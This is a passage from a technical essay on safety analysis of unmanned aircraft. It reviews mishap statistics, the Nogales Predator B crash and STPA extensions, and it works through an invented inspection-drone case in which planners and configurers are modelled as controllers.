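Tvaryanas, Thompson and Constable found human factors in 133 of 221 mishaps from 1994 to 2003 (*U.S. Military Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Mishaps*, 2005). The term "human factors" covers training, workload and the design of displays as well as slips and bad decisions. Manning, Rash and colleagues found human error in 18 of 56 Army accidents (*The Role of Human Causal Factors in U.S. Army Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Accidents*, 2004). Williams counted each type of aircraft separately, thinking them too different to combine.

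| Accidents reviewed | Total | Involving human factors or human error |
|---|---|---|
| All services (Tvaryanas and colleagues) | 221 | 133 (60%) |
| Army (Manning and colleagues) | 56 | 18 (32%) |
| Navy Pioneer (Williams) | 239 | 68 (28%) |
| Army Hunter (Williams) | 32 | 15 (47%) |
| Army Shadow (Williams) | 24 | 5 (21%) |
| Air Force Predator (Williams) | 12 | 8 (67%) |
| Air Force Global Hawk (Williams) | 3 | 1 (33%) |

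The Pioneer and the Hunter provide the best support for the operator-centred view. A pilot standing outside landed each aircraft by hand, and left and right were reversed for the pilot whenever the aircraft flew towards them. Landing and take-off errors accounted for 53 of the Pioneer's 68 human-factors accidents and 10 of the Hunter's 15. An analyst who looked only at the aircraft and its pilot would have found the main problem in both cases.

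The pattern is different for aircraft that land automatically. The Shadow used a launcher and an automatic landing system, and human factors played a part in only a fifth of its accidents, though the landing system itself failed in a quarter of them. The Global Hawk was the most automated of the five aircraft, and its one human-factors accident came from the planning process, although a single accident is weak evidence. The figures that best support a focus on operators come from aircraft steered with a hand controller, so they may not apply well to a drone that follows a stored route.

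### How HFACS sorts the causes

To work out what share of these totals belongs to planners, configurers and goal-setters, we need to know how the reviewers sorted the causes. Two of the three reviews used a scheme from Shappell and Wiegmann (2000), *The Human Factors Analysis and Classification System* (HFACS). The scheme was needed because, according to the report's abstract, most accident databases were not suited to the study of human error.

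Someone using HFACS reads the accident report and assigns each human cause to one of four levels, then to a narrower category within that level. The table shows how many of the Army's 18 human-error accidents had a cause at each level, with an invented example of how a decision made before the run might be classified. The percentages add up to more than 100 because an accident can have causes at several levels.

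| Level | What it covers | Army accidents, of 18 | A decision that might go here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe acts | Mistakes and deliberate rule-breaking | 11 | A technician changes a stored limit without permission |
| Preconditions | Fatigue, poor teamwork, state of mind | 1 | A planner writes the route after a sleepless night |
| Unsafe supervision | Poor training or oversight, wrong data supplied | 9 | A manager gives the planner an old map |
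| Organisational influences | Money, procedures, time pressure, unclear aims | 8 | A company sets a deadline that leaves no time for checks |

The real cases are just as scattered. In one Army accident, a student changed a programmed database without approval, against the standard procedure. Manning and colleagues coded this as a violation, which puts it among the unsafe acts. The student was acting as a configurer, but the accident is grouped with ones in which pilots misjudged the wind. All of them count towards the 61% from which the review concludes that individual mistakes deserve special attention.

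Williams used simpler categories but had similar trouble. One Hunter accident began when a ground worker switched off the autopilot, but Williams classified it under display design because nothing on the crew's screens showed that the autopilot was off. Williams gave maintenance errors their own category, partly because maintenance workers are not flight crew, but kept the Global Hawk's planning error under human factors, even though mission planners are not flight crew either. Each choice is defensible, but the totals do not list planners or configurers separately.

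Later versions of HFACS do not solve this. Under version 7.0, the US Department of Defense (DoD) attributes supervisory and organisational factors to the mishap rather than to a specific person. This may well discourage scapegoating, but it also discards information about who held which role. According to The Mobility Forum's *Human Factors Analysis and Classification System 8.0*, version 8.0 includes a code for leaders who assess risk poorly during pre-mission work and event planning. That code covers a commander who approves a plan without considering its dangers, but a planner's error in typing the wrong height into the plan would presumably be coded differently.

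A researcher could reread the original reports and record each person's role, but the Army's records would be a poor place to start. They gave no cause for 17 of the 56 accidents. Where the reports had details such as age, sleep and hours on duty, Manning and colleagues recorded them only for the operator, although supervisors and support staff were also involved in some accidents. These counts therefore couldn't be used to test a claim that planning and configuration cause 5% of accidents, or 50%.

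### The Nogales crash, read from the cockpit and from the organisation

A single well-documented accident can show what an operator-centred analysis finds and misses better than the totals can. On 25 April 2006 a Predator B, a drone with a wingspan of 20 metres, crashed within 100 yards of a house near Nogales, Arizona. Nobody was hurt. US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) owned the drone and used it to watch the border, and its manufacturer, General Atomics, flew it under contract.

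NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2007), a letter to CBP, describes a ground station with two almost identical consoles, one for the pilot and one for the camera operator. On the console being used to fly the aircraft, a lever controlled the engine's fuel valve, and its middle position cut off the fuel. On the other console, the matching lever controlled the camera's iris, and the middle position locked the iris.

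That night the pilot's console froze, so he transferred control to the camera console without consulting the checklist, which included matching the levers first. The camera lever was in its usual middle position, and the engine stopped.

The pilot saw the aircraft losing height but did not know why. The main display on the second console was not showing engine data, and the station used the same warning tone for every fault. He tried to send the aircraft onto its lost-link route, a stored path it flies when it loses contact with the ground. By then the aircraft was running on battery and had switched off its satellite connection to save power. Carrigan, Long and colleagues explain in *Human Factors Analysis of Predator B Crash* that the automatic engine restart needed that connection. The aircraft sank behind the terrain, out of radio range, and glided into the ground.

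The official probable cause was the pilot's failure to use the checklist, together with the absence of an instructor who was supposed to be in the room. Although this resembles the single site of blame that the York paper warned about, an analysis of the vehicle with its operator also covers the control interface. It could have found the lever that did two different things, the poor warnings and the restart function that lost its connection whenever the engine stopped. Engineers could fix all of these without knowing how CBP ran its programme, for instance by blocking a transfer of control when the lever positions don't match. Analysing the Combined Autonomous System would have worked rather well for the event that stopped the engine.

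In *The Hidden Human Factors in Unmanned Aerial Vehicles*, Johnson and Shea (2008) charted the events and the conditions that made each one more likely, and traced those conditions back into the organisation. The consoles had frozen nine times in three months, and staff had got used to working around the fault. Before this flight they had dealt with one freeze by swapping a circuit board between the two consoles, which may have moved the problem to the backup. The pilot had 519 hours on the older Predator A, which has no such lever, and only 27 on the Predator B. CBP required no minimum hours on a particular model. It also regulated its own flights, and Johnson and Shea suggest that an independent regulator might have pressed harder on these problems.

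Carrigan and colleagues applied HFACS to the same crash and added that the pilot had not completed 5 of his 32 required training events. A trainee official had approved him verbally, on condition that an instructor was present. They argue that the NTSB concentrated on the operators' errors and missed organisational causes that HFACS uncovered. This is partly fair, but the NTSB letter also discusses maintenance, training and CBP's weak oversight of its contractor at length. Both reanalyses take their facts about the crash from the NTSB's investigation and differ from it mainly in how much weight they give those facts.

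The NTSB also examined the work of people who had planned the flight. Another contractor, Organizational Strategies, had written the lost-link routes, and CBP accepted them as proposed. Each route was a loop that the aircraft would fly if nobody regained contact, until it ran out of fuel and crashed somewhere along the route. The NTSB found no standard, safety-based method for choosing these routes, and too little thought about the homes and other property underneath. CBP had also changed some of the routes without telling air traffic control.

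Pilots also did part of the configuration. They entered an altitude for the lost-link route at the start of a mission and were supposed to raise it as the aircraft moved into areas that required more height. One pilot left it unchanged and did not understand the possible consequences. Carrigan and colleagues list this under preconditions and suggest that a higher setting might have given the crew more time to regain contact. That is doubtful here, because an aircraft without engine power descends regardless of its lost-link altitude setting.

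The routes therefore did not cause the Nogales crash. They were a separate hazard. On another night, the link might have failed with the engine running, and the aircraft might have circled over houses until it ran out of fuel. The routes may also have made people complacent. According to Carrigan and colleagues, the frozen consoles seemed less urgent because the aircraft had a lost-link plan. An analyst who treated that plan as a fixed part of the vehicle could easily have made the same assumption.

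The people who set the goals get less attention in the accident analyses. The NTSB acknowledges that CBP had orders to start the programme and begin flying within a very short time, but does not examine how those orders affected the training, spare parts or routes. The contractor, Organizational Strategies, has one oval in Johnson and Shea's chart, which records that it developed the routes, and no entry in Carrigan and colleagues' table of errors. Neither analysis covers what CBP had told the contractor about the ground below the routes, or whether the contractor learned where the aircraft flew.

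## The case for modelling planners, configurers and goal-setters as controllers

STPA analysts routinely ask what beliefs an operator's commands are based on and what feedback the operator gets. They can ask the same about anyone whose decisions constrain the vehicle, and planners, configurers and goal-setters would then appear in the analysis as controllers. In the CBP case, analysts would ask what CBP told its contractor about the ground and whether the contractor learned where the aircraft flew.

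### Why a planner counts as a controller

Whoever wrote the Nogales lost-link routes fits STPA's definition of a controller. The routes were stored commands, and the writer must have had some beliefs about the aircraft and the land below. A new house could make those beliefs wrong, and the writer would know only if someone reported it. An analyst who includes the writer in the control structure has to draw an arrow for that report. If nobody can say who would send it, the analyst has found a problem before it causes a crash.

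Analysts also list each controller's responsibilities. An analyst doing this for Hitomi would have found that nobody was assigned to confirm that the simulation had taken place. This argument relies on hindsight, because before the loss an analyst would not have known which of the many people around the satellite to examine so closely.

Montes (2016) suggests a way to treat planners as controllers, even though a planner may send one file and go home. In *Using STPA to Inform Developmental Product Testing*, his doctoral thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), Montes, a US Air Force officer, divides work into phases such as planning, operating, debriefing and repair. He observes that people higher in a control structure usually act at longer intervals. In one of his examples, a factory supervisor adjusts the assembly line every fifteen minutes, and a manager checks on the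 supervisor every two hours. By the same reasoning, a planner who revises a route each month after reading the operators' reports is part of a slow control loop.

If the reports never arrive, the loop is open. That seems a reason to include the planner, because STPA analysts look for missing feedback.

Montes notes that analysts often apply STPA only to the operating phase. He thinks a complete control structure would cover every phase, so a pilot and a maintenance technician would both appear above the aircraft. A planner belongs there too, because planning is also a phase.

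### Extensions that explain one person's decisions

Putting a planner in the diagram does not explain why the planner might give a bad command. Montes thinks basic STPA oversimplifies people, because the analyst examines a person's beliefs and decisions in the same way as a computer's. Several researchers have added more detailed questions, though mostly with operators in mind.

Thornberry (2014), in *Extending the human controller methodology in Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA)*, added two categories of cause. One is flawed detection and interpretation of feedback, since a person can receive information without noticing or understanding it. The other concerns *affordances*, the psychological term for the actions a person perceives as possible. A person may see a way to give a command that is inappropriate at that moment, or fail to see a way to give one that is needed. Thornberry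 wrote about operators, but neither category depends on the vehicle being in motion. A planner can overlook a warning at the bottom of a long list, and a "do not modify" menu option gives the planner an easy way to avoid a decision.

*Engineering for Humans* (France and Thomas, 2017) concentrates on why an unsafe action can look appropriate to the person taking it, using the pilots' control of the aircraft's pitch in the loss of Air France flight 447 as its example. The slides for an earlier project with General Motors, *STPA Applied to Automotive Automated Parking Assist* (Green, Vernacchia and colleagues, 2016), divide a person's process model into beliefs about the current state of the process, how it behaves and the environment. The analyst also asks how the person came to hold and update those beliefs.

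This division works rather well for planners and configurers. Hitomi's configurer and the Global Hawk's planners were wrong about how their software would behave, which is a different problem from not knowing the current state of the thrusters or the taxiway. A planner controls the vehicle through planning software, so the planner's process model must include both. A preview of the commands the software generated might have helped with either mistake, but better training on the vehicles would not have.

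The published uses of the method concern operators. France compared how four versions of automated parking, each with a different level of automation, would affect the driver's behaviour. *A System Safety Assessment of an Unmanned, Solar-Powered Stratospheric Aircraft* (Stoll, 2020) applied the method to an aircraft from the German Aerospace Center and built the detailed scenarios around its safety pilot.

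Montes's own extension, STPA-RC ("refined controller analysis"), builds on Thornberry's work and is intended for any controller, human or machine. An analyst can work through its eight parts in any order. The invented examples below concern someone who writes lost-link routes for a border drone.

| Part of STPA-RC | What the analyst examines | How a route writer might go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Information availability | What information reaches the person | Nobody reports that the patrol area has moved |
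| Detection | Whether the person notices it | New houses are on a map layer the writer never opens |
| Process model | What the person believes | The writer thinks the drone will land itself when fuel runs low |
| Control algorithm | How the person decides | The writer chooses the shortest loop without asking for housing data |
| Action generation | Whether the person carries out the decision correctly | The writer types a longitude into the latitude box |
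| Workspace | Surroundings and workload | The writer is preparing five routes at once |
| Human variability | Differences in health, fatigue, eyesight and attitude to risk | The writer has just worked a night shift |
| Influences | Culture, rules, training and earlier settings | The customer has always accepted routes without comment |

Under information availability, Montes separates the information that designers meant a person to have from the information the person actually uses. For example, a copilot may watch the pilot's hands on the controls instead of the instruments, and lose this source if a new design keeps the controls still. Planners probably depend on informal sources too. If a planner hears about problems from the pilots over lunch, moving the planning to a contractor in another city removes that feedback, even though the official procedure stays the same.

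He also introduces *affordance feedback*, which shows people what they have commanded but not what the system has done. The target speed displayed on a car's cruise control is an example. A configurer who uploads a file and sees a tick on the screen has received this kind of feedback, and may get no other if they never see the flight. The tick may show that the upload worked, but not that the return height suits the next site.

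The most useful part for goal-setting is probably the process model, which Montes divides into behaviour, modes and motives. Behaviour is what the controlled thing is doing. Modes include who is controlling what and which stage of the operation the system is in. Motives are the purposes behind a person's immediate objectives, and the analyst looks for two problems with them. People may have personal motives, such as a pilot who rushes a landing to get home early. They may also misunderstand how the organisation's aims translate into objectives at their own level. A planner who receives only the instruction "photograph the whole roof by Friday" could easily misunderstand the aims behind it.

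Montes admits that this part needs more research, and he does not say how an analyst should trace a motive from one level to the next. His account at least gives the analyst a reason to ask the goal-setter which aim should take priority when two conflict.

### Settings as influences or as commands

Planners and configurers enter most directly in the last row of the table, but analysts can use that row in a way that leaves them out. Montes developed the influences part for analysts who model only the operating phase, so that they can treat decisions from other phases as influences on the people and machines in that phase. One type of influence, *settings and configurations*, includes a switch that a technician left in the wrong position. It also includes a one-time objective from management, such as an airline telling its pilots that, for one day, saving fuel matters more than saving time.

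An analyst using this part would notice that an earlier setting, such as a wrong return height, can cause trouble during the flight. But if the configurer is treated only as a source of influences, the analyst has no particular reason to ask why the configurer chose that height, or to examine that person's beliefs, workload or feedback. The analyst may then recommend that the operator check the setting before take-off, which puts the work back on the operator.

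The analyst could explore the same questions in more depth by modelling the planning phase by itself. Montes says the phase under study could be planning or maintenance instead of operations. The planner would then be the main controller, the plan would be what the planner controls, and a late customer request would be one of the influences. This seems the better use of STPA-RC for a vehicle whose important decisions come before launch, but it requires a second analysis.

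Montes tried the extension on a procedure that lets an airliner over the ocean climb with less distance from other aircraft than the normal rules require. He examined one unsafe command, a crew starting the climb when conditions were wrong. An STPA team had analysed this case in 2012, and Thornberry had revised the analysis in 2014. Montes added scenarios about confusing feedback, mistaken modes, badly ranked objectives and working conditions. However, he describes the influences in this example as "notional", so the exercise provides little evidence of how well an analyst could find real ones. He also expects that people familiar with the procedure would find scenarios he missed.

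He considers such people essential for this part of the analysis. Habits that staff have picked up from one another are harder for an outsider to find than written rules. An analyst could read all of an operating company's manuals without learning that planners always copy the previous customer's settings.

### Commands that are unsafe only together

In the earlier example of the roof drone, two employees' height settings together would have made the drone fly home below the top of a chimney. An analyst who models each employee separately might find nothing wrong, because each command was safe without the other.

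*System-Theoretic Safety Analysis for Teams of Collaborative Controllers* (Kopeikin, 2024) introduces STPA-Teaming, an extension for controllers who share work. The analyst looks for unsafe *combinations* of commands, and considers gaps in authority, overlaps, transfers and mismatches. The two height settings would be an overlap, since both employees can limit how high the drone flies. A gap would be a setting that everyone thinks someone else has checked. The analyst then looks for causes in nine features of collaboration, which Kopeikin drew from how teams establish roles, coordinate and help one another.

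Kopeikin applied the technique to crewed and uncrewed aircraft working together and found causes that an earlier hazard analysis of the same system had missed. The result is encouraging, but Kopeikin invented the technique and is likely to apply it unusually well. It is also uncertain how well the technique fits configuration. Aircraft that fly together can exchange information and adjust, while two employees who change settings months apart may not know that they are part of a team.

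Another extension, STPA-Coordination, lists nine elements of coordination for the analyst to check, including authority, communication, predictability and common understanding. In *Engineering Safe Human-Autonomy Teaming in Swarm Drone Simulator Applications*, Stensrud, Valaker and colleagues (2026) used it at the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment to study a five-day course that certifies people to control Valkyrie, a system of several cooperating drones. Trainees had a day and a half in the classroom, a day in a simulator and two and a half days of real flying, with up to three drones at a time.

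The trainees alternated between mission operator, who gave the drones tasks and watched what they found, and vehicle operator, who handled launches, landings and batteries. The researchers collected voice recordings, system messages, observers' notes and debriefings. Their published analysis centres on two sessions on 1 February 2024, one cut short by gusts and the other completed under low cloud.

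Trainees sometimes could not tell whether a message was an order or a suggestion from a colleague, especially when they were swapping jobs. Alerts such as "new detection" piled up, and people missed some or reacted late. The drones responded automatically and reliably to a lost link or a low battery, but trainees were unsure which sensor a drone would prioritise and whether it would continue its assigned task.

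That last uncertainty is partly about configuration, because somebody had decided in advance how the drones would behave. But the only people in the model are the two operators and an instructor, who could change the scenario during the exercise. The model leaves out whoever chose the sensor priorities, so the analysis can show that operators did not understand the choice, but not whether the person who made it knew how they would interpret it. The mission operator set goals, but did so during the run and next to a colleague who could ask what the goals meant. Stensrud and colleagues recommend clearer displays of authority and task status, and more scenario-based training. They report that their measures helped, but do not compare trainees before and after.

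### Three published analyses of unmanned vehicles

*Hazard Analysis for Human Supervisory Control of Multiple Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (Johnson, Kopeikin and colleagues, 2021) comes closest to a complete model of supervision. It models one operator supervising several aircraft. The operator gives the system a *mission intent*, meaning objectives and constraints, and software called the fleet controller proposes a plan. The operator approves or denies the plan, and the fleet controller sends tasks to the aircraft. The losses include mission failure as well as injury and damage, which matters for planning because a safe plan can still fail to achieve the mission's objectives.

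The full analysis produced 130 loss scenarios, 65 design recommendations and 64 questions for the designers. The published examples follow a single unsafe command, approving a plan too late:

- The plan becomes urgent after the operator receives it, and nothing alerts the operator.
- The fleet controller revises the plan so often that the operator can never finish reviewing it.
- The situation changes between approval and execution, so the aircraft carry out a plan that no longer serves the mission.

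For the last case, the researchers suggest several causes. The system may let an operator approve plans far in advance, prevent changes after approval or fail to detect that a change has made an approved plan invalid. These conditions closely resemble ordinary mission planning, in which people approve a plan long before the vehicle carries it out. PX4 provides an example of the last cause, because it does not recheck an uploaded mission when someone changes the geofence parameters. Johnson and colleagues also ask who has to make sure that a command is still appropriate between approval and execution, and when it is acceptable to approve a plan in advance. An operating company could put these designers' questions to its planners unchanged.

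Goal-setting gets less attention. The researchers include mission intent as a command in their diagram and list providing it among the operator's responsibilities, but all their worked examples concern approving plans. They say that they identified unsafe versions of the other commands in the same way, which should include giving the wrong intent or giving it too late, but they do not print any of these. The abstract of a related MIT thesis, *STPA Hazard Analysis of Human Supervisory Control of Multiple Unmanned Aerials Systems* (Johnson, 2021), does not mention intent.

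The diagram also has nobody above the operator, so the operator both sets the goal and approves the plan, and can notice if the plan doesn't match what they wanted. That check is weaker when a customer or commander sets the goal and someone else approves the plan. In that case, an analyst would need to add another controller at the top of the diagram, and an arrow showing how the goal-setter learns what the operator thinks the goal is.

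Plioutsias, Karanikas and Chatzimihailidou, in *Hazard Analysis and Safety Requirements for Small Drone Operations* (2017), did include parties above the operator in the control hierarchy. They applied STPA to a generic small drone and found 20 unsafe control actions and 31 causal factors. From these they derived 70 safety requirements, and for each one they stated what the aviation authority, the manufacturer, the user and the drone's automation had to do. For example, the drone must land when its power falls below a certain level. The authority puts this requirement in the regulations, the manufacturer defines the level, and the user lands the drone, or the automation does so when it is in control.

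They then compared the requirements with the manuals of 19 popular drones from 10 manufacturers. The best model met 78% of the manufacturer's requirements and 79% of those for automation, and the worst met 30% and 21%. More expensive drones tended to meet more requirements, and the correlation with price was strongest for automation, at 0.82 with prices from April 2016 and 0.59 with prices from May 2017. A manual is only indirect evidence of how a drone behaves, but these figures suggest that a buyer also chooses how many safeguards the operator will have.

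Assigning 70 requirements to four parties improves on holding the pilot responsible for everything. But all 20 unsafe control actions belong to the operator. They are based on nine commands, such as ascend, turn and slow down, and none of these is "store a return height" or "upload a route". Plioutsias and colleagues say that a full analysis of the authority and manufacturer was outside their scope, so they can require a manufacturer to define a low-battery level but have not examined how the manufacturer might get it wrong. They also leave out the company's own configurer, who may choose that level on an autopilot such as PX4.

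In the other case, Baumgart and Punnekkat analysed a fleet of driverless vehicles that carry crushed rock between two machines in a quarry (*1.2 Identifying hazardous system behaviour*, a guidance page from the University of York). A fleet control system gives each vehicle its missions, and a site operator monitors the quarry from a control room. A worker can take over one vehicle by remote control, for instance to remove it for repair.

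They analysed this takeover and found 15 unsafe control actions in a first session. For example, the fleet control system might release a vehicle by mistake, so that it keeps moving with nobody in control. Their description of the site includes mission-setting, but the part they analysed does not, so the 15 do not include a supervisor sending a vehicle through an area where people are working.

Baumgart and Punnekkat, who are more critical of STPA than the MIT researchers are, object that the analyst examines one command at a time and so cannot find hazards that arise from a combination, from failures that spread or from vehicles with conflicting information about the state of the site. This slightly overstates the problem, because an unsafe control action always includes a context, and the context can mention what somebody else has done. An analyst could write that raising the return height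 is unsafe when another setting caps the climb, but would have to think of the other setting first. Baumgart and Punnekkat propose adding formal models of each vehicle's states, while Kopeikin proposes searching the combinations systematically.

None of the three analyses, as published, works through the commands of a separate planner or configurer. They do show that analysts can include several levels of decision-making in one model and get specific recommendations from it. The argument that this would work equally well for someone whose work ended before launch still relies mostly on analogy.

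### How far the control structure should extend

The main objection to modelling everyone is that the structure can grow without limit. For example, the configurer received a value from a manufacturer, who followed a standard written by a committee. Johnson and colleagues needed 130 scenarios for a single operator and very simplified software. Each additional person adds commands, and the analyst has to consider four ways each command could be unsafe and several causes for each way.

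The number of combinations grows even faster. With *n* commands there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so going from 9 commands to 18 more than quadruples the number of pairs, from 36 to 153. Groups of three add more. A small drone company could not work through all this for a roof inspection, and a large one might produce a document that nobody reads.

The usual reply is that STPA starts with a very abstract model and adds detail step by step. Thomas (2020), in *STPA intro*, argues for this approach over brute force. Johnson and colleagues worked this way, treating each aircraft's flight controller as one box. Kopeikin's procedure for finding unsafe combinations also uses abstraction to keep their number manageable. For a roof drone, an analyst might begin with one box for everybody who prepares the flight. If the only serious problem turned out to be the return height, the analyst could divide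 that box just enough to show who sets the height.

This is a good answer to the problem of detail, but it works less well when the hazard lies inside a box that the analyst has not divided. At Hitomi, the request for a simulation went astray between people who were all preparing the same change. A diagram with a single box labelled "ground team" would not have shown the misunderstanding. The analyst needs some reason to divide a box before an accident happens. A practical rule might be to do so wherever work passes from one person or company to another, since several of the losses began at such a handover.

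An analyst who starts with an abstract model also still has to decide which people to include. Montes comes closer to a rule for when to stop adding detail. He says the model should be detailed enough to focus on whatever the engineers want to influence through design and operating recommendations. By this standard, a drone company would model its own planners and configurers, because it can change their tools, deadlines and feedback. It would probably treat the aviation regulator as part of the system's environment.

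The rule is sensible, but what it leaves out depends on who is paying for the analysis. A contractor flying the Predator B might have left out CBP's orders to start quickly because it could not change them, while CBP could at least have asked for more time.

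## A worked hazard analysis of an inspection drone

This case is invented so that one analysis can cover everyone from the manager who wants the photographs to the operator on the day of the flight. It illustrates the method but is not evidence that the method works, because whoever invents a case already knows where the flaw is. The drone's less obvious behaviours come from real autopilots and planning software, though no single product has all of them.

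### The site, the people and the feedback they get

A water company owns a pumping station in a valley and a storage tank on the far side of a low ridge. A phone mast stands on the ridge, 300 metres from the pumping station, and the tank is 200 metres beyond the mast in the same direction. Every week a drone takes off from the pumping station, flies around the mast at a safe distance, photographs the tank and returns the same way. The company has permission to fly it out of the operator's sight. The ridge sometimes blocks the radio link.

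The losses are injury, damage to property (including the drone) and a failed inspection. Four hazards could lead to them:

- H1: The drone is too close to a structure or a person.
- H2: The drone is outside the area where the company may fly.
- H3: The drone has too little battery left to land safely.
- H4: The tank has gone too long without a usable inspection.

The control structure has four people and a computer.

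| Controller | Commands | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Goal-setter, a manager at the water company | What to inspect, how often and by when | Photographs and a monthly count of finished inspections |
| Mission planner, at a contractor's office | The route and the lost-link plan | A preview of the route and a list of the drone's settings |
| Configurer, at the depot | Return height, height limit and geofence | Confirmation that the drone has stored each value, and repair reports |
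| Operator, at the pumping station | Launch, pause, return and manual control | Position, height, battery level and video, while the link works |
| Autopilot | Motor speeds | Satellite position, air pressure and link status |

The planner and the configurer receive no information about an ordinary flight. They also have no contact with each other, so the diagram has no sideways arrow between them. Leveson and Thomas allow such arrows for controllers who inform each other without giving orders. The planner sees a number that the configurer chose but not the reason for it, and the configurer never sees the route.

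### Unsafe commands that wait to take effect

A complete entry in the list of unsafe control actions names the controller, the type, the command, the context and the hazard. The context has to be the actual conditions, not what the controller believes them to be. For an autobrake, the context is simple to state because the wheels respond almost as soon as the unit gives the command. But a planner might store a return path on Monday that the drone first uses on Thursday. Whether that path is dangerous depends on Thursday's conditions, so the analyst should write the context for the moment when the command takes effect.

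The table applies the four types to the three non-operators.

| Type | Goal-setter | Mission planner | Configurer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omitted | Sets no priority between the deadline and the wind limit in a windy week (H1, H4) | Writes no lost-link plan for a route where the ridge blocks the radio (H1, H2) | Stores no exclusion zone around a mast on the direct line home (H1) |
| Given in the wrong context | Orders close-up photographs while people are working on the tank (H1) | Stores a direct return when the mast on that line is taller than the return height allows (H1) | Stores a return height of 60 metres when the direct line home crosses something 65 metres above launch (H1) |
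| Wrong time or order | Adds a second tank after the planner has checked the battery needed (H3) | Uploads an old route after the configurer has raised the return height (H1) | Lowers the height limit after the planner has checked the lost-link plan (H1) |
| In force too long or too briefly | Keeps the weekly deadline after the site has grown from one tank to five (H1, H4) | Keeps an emergency landing point after the company has built a car park there (H1) | Keeps a return height after the phone company has put up a taller mast (H1) |

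When a planner omits a command, the drone usually does something anyway. PX4's *Return Mode (Generic Vehicle)* describes seven ways of choosing a return path, with rules for when part of the plan is missing. One of them follows the stored mission, but if no mission exists, the vehicle flies directly home. Another goes only to approved landing points, and if there are none, a multicopter lands where it is. A preflight check is supposed to stop it from taking off without an approved landing point. When a contingency plan is missing, an analyst should therefore ask what the software will do instead and whether anyone at the company knows.

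The planner's and configurer's entries in the second row describe the same crash, caused by the combination of the direct path and the return height. Both entries are worth keeping because either person could have prevented the crash, but each would have needed different information.

Mistakes in the order of steps are easy to overlook because every value may have been right when somebody checked it. According to SPH Engineering's *Autopilot parameters*, the planning software UgCS changes the return height on some drones if the route contains its own emergency return height. Suppose the configurer raises the return height, and the next day the planner uploads last month's route, which still contains the old height. The upload restores the old height, although the planner only meant to send a route.

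The fourth type covers only commands that have a duration. A stored limit qualifies because it stays in force until somebody changes it, possibly for years. An analyst could also treat storing and removing the limit as two separate commands, so that a limit left in place too long counts as a removal that came late or never. Leveson and Thomas point out that both versions cover the same problems. Treating the limit as continuous seems better here because it leads the analyst to ask who is responsible for removing it, and nobody in this company is.

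### The return height and the mast

The configurer set the return height for the whole fleet to 60 metres above the launch point. Most of the company's sites are flat and have nothing taller than 40 metres, so this normally leaves at least 20 metres to spare.

The mast is 40 metres tall and stands on ground 25 metres higher than the pumping station, so its top is 65 metres above the launch point. The planning software shows "Return height: 60 m", measured from the launch point, so the drone will pass 5 metres below the top of the mast. The planner knows how tall the mast is but takes the setting to mean height above the ground, which would put the drone 20 metres above the mast.

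If *h* is the return height above launch, *g* is how far the ground rises between the launch point and the obstacle, and *m* is the height of the obstacle, then:

- true clearance = *h* − *g* − *m* = 60 − 25 − 40 = −5 metres
- clearance the planner expects = *h* − *m* = 60 − 40 = 20 metres

The planner's error equals *g*, the rise in the ground. At a flat site *g* is zero, so the planner could have misread the setting for years at such sites without getting a clearance wrong.

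Suppose the link drops while the drone is at the tank, 30 metres above launch. The drone waits three seconds, the delay DJI gives for its drones when they lose the remote controller's signal. It then climbs 30 metres at 3 metres per second and flies home at 10 metres per second. It reaches the mast 33 seconds after the link dropped. The operator cannot stop it, and may not know that it is flying home.

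As with Hitomi's thruster settings, the wrong value has no effect until a safeguard uses it. Ordinary flights go around the mast. Even a lost link might be harmless, because a PX4 vehicle already above its return height flies home at its current height. If the drone had been 70 metres up when the link dropped, it would have cleared the mast by 5 metres, and the company might have taken this as proof that the lost-link plan worked.

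The planner's reading is reasonable because it would be correct on some drones. ArduPilot lets the configurer choose whether the return height is measured from the launch point or from the terrain. INAV's *Navigation Mode* describes another open-source autopilot, where the same stored number can be an exact height, an extra margin or a minimum, depending on a second setting. The next table shows what a setting of "60" would do at the mast if the drone were 30 metres above launch when the link dropped and had been no higher than 45 metres on that flight.

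| What "60" means | Height above launch at the mast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Height above launch (the invented drone) | 60 m | 5 m below the top |
| Height above the ground (ArduPilot, terrain option) | 85 m | 20 m above the top |
| Margin added to the current height (INAV) | 90 m | 25 m above the top |
| Minimum, if the flight has been no higher (INAV 4.1 onwards) | 60 m | 5 m below the top |
| Nothing, because the drone uses the flight's greatest height (the same INAV mode before 4.1) | 45 m | 20 m below the top |

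Manuals do not always make clear what a height is measured from. PX4's summary of its return settings gives a default return height of 60 metres without stating the reference point, although the next line states it for the descent height. In a forum thread called *Unwanted terrain following during RTL*, an ArduPilot user describes the opposite mismatch. The mission used heights relative to launch, but the return followed the terrain and sometimes took the drone very high above home. The user knew which setting controlled this but thought changing it every time was too complicated.

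### Further scenarios with Thomas's formal approach

So far, the analysis has one explanation of why the planner might store a dangerous return path, and it came from already knowing the answer. Practitioners told Thomas that finding such explanations, the last step of STPA, felt ad hoc compared with the search for unsafe control actions. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2024) gives this step a fixed structure, with four classes of scenario for every unsafe control action.

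In class 1 the controller gives an unsafe command despite adequate information, and in class 2 the information is inadequate. This is the same distinction as in the Ariane case. In classes 3 and 4 the controller gives a safe command. In class 3 the command changes or disappears on its way to the controlled process, and in class 4 it arrives but the process behaves as if it hadn't. Thomas words each class separately for each of the four types of unsafe control action, which gives 16 templates.

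The analyst first writes one broad scenario for each class and looks for solutions to it, then looks for detailed causes and solutions to those. Starting with the broad scenario can save a lot of work, since one design change may deal with a whole group of causes before anyone has listed them.

Thomas's main example is the Mars Polar Lander, a spacecraft that shut down its engines while still above Mars and hit the surface at 80 km/h. In the class 2 scenario, the touchdown signal does not show that the lander is in the air. The analyst assumes that no sensor has failed and asks what a working sensor must have detected. It must have detected vibration above a threshold, so the analyst asks the engineers what could shake the feet in mid-air. One possible cause is the legs unfolding during the descent, which is what happened.

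Applied to the planner's direct return path, the four classes give these scenarios:

| Class | Planner's command | Scenario |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unsafe, with adequate information | The software shows "60 m above launch" and the height of the ridge, but the planner checks only the planned route for obstacles |
| 2 | Unsafe, with inadequate information | The software shows only "60 m" |
| 3 | Safe, but the drone receives something else | The planner stores a return height of 85 metres with the route, and a colleague then uploads an older copy containing 60 |
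| 4 | Safe and received, but the drone does something else | The drone stores 85 metres, but a height limit of 70 metres stops the climb |

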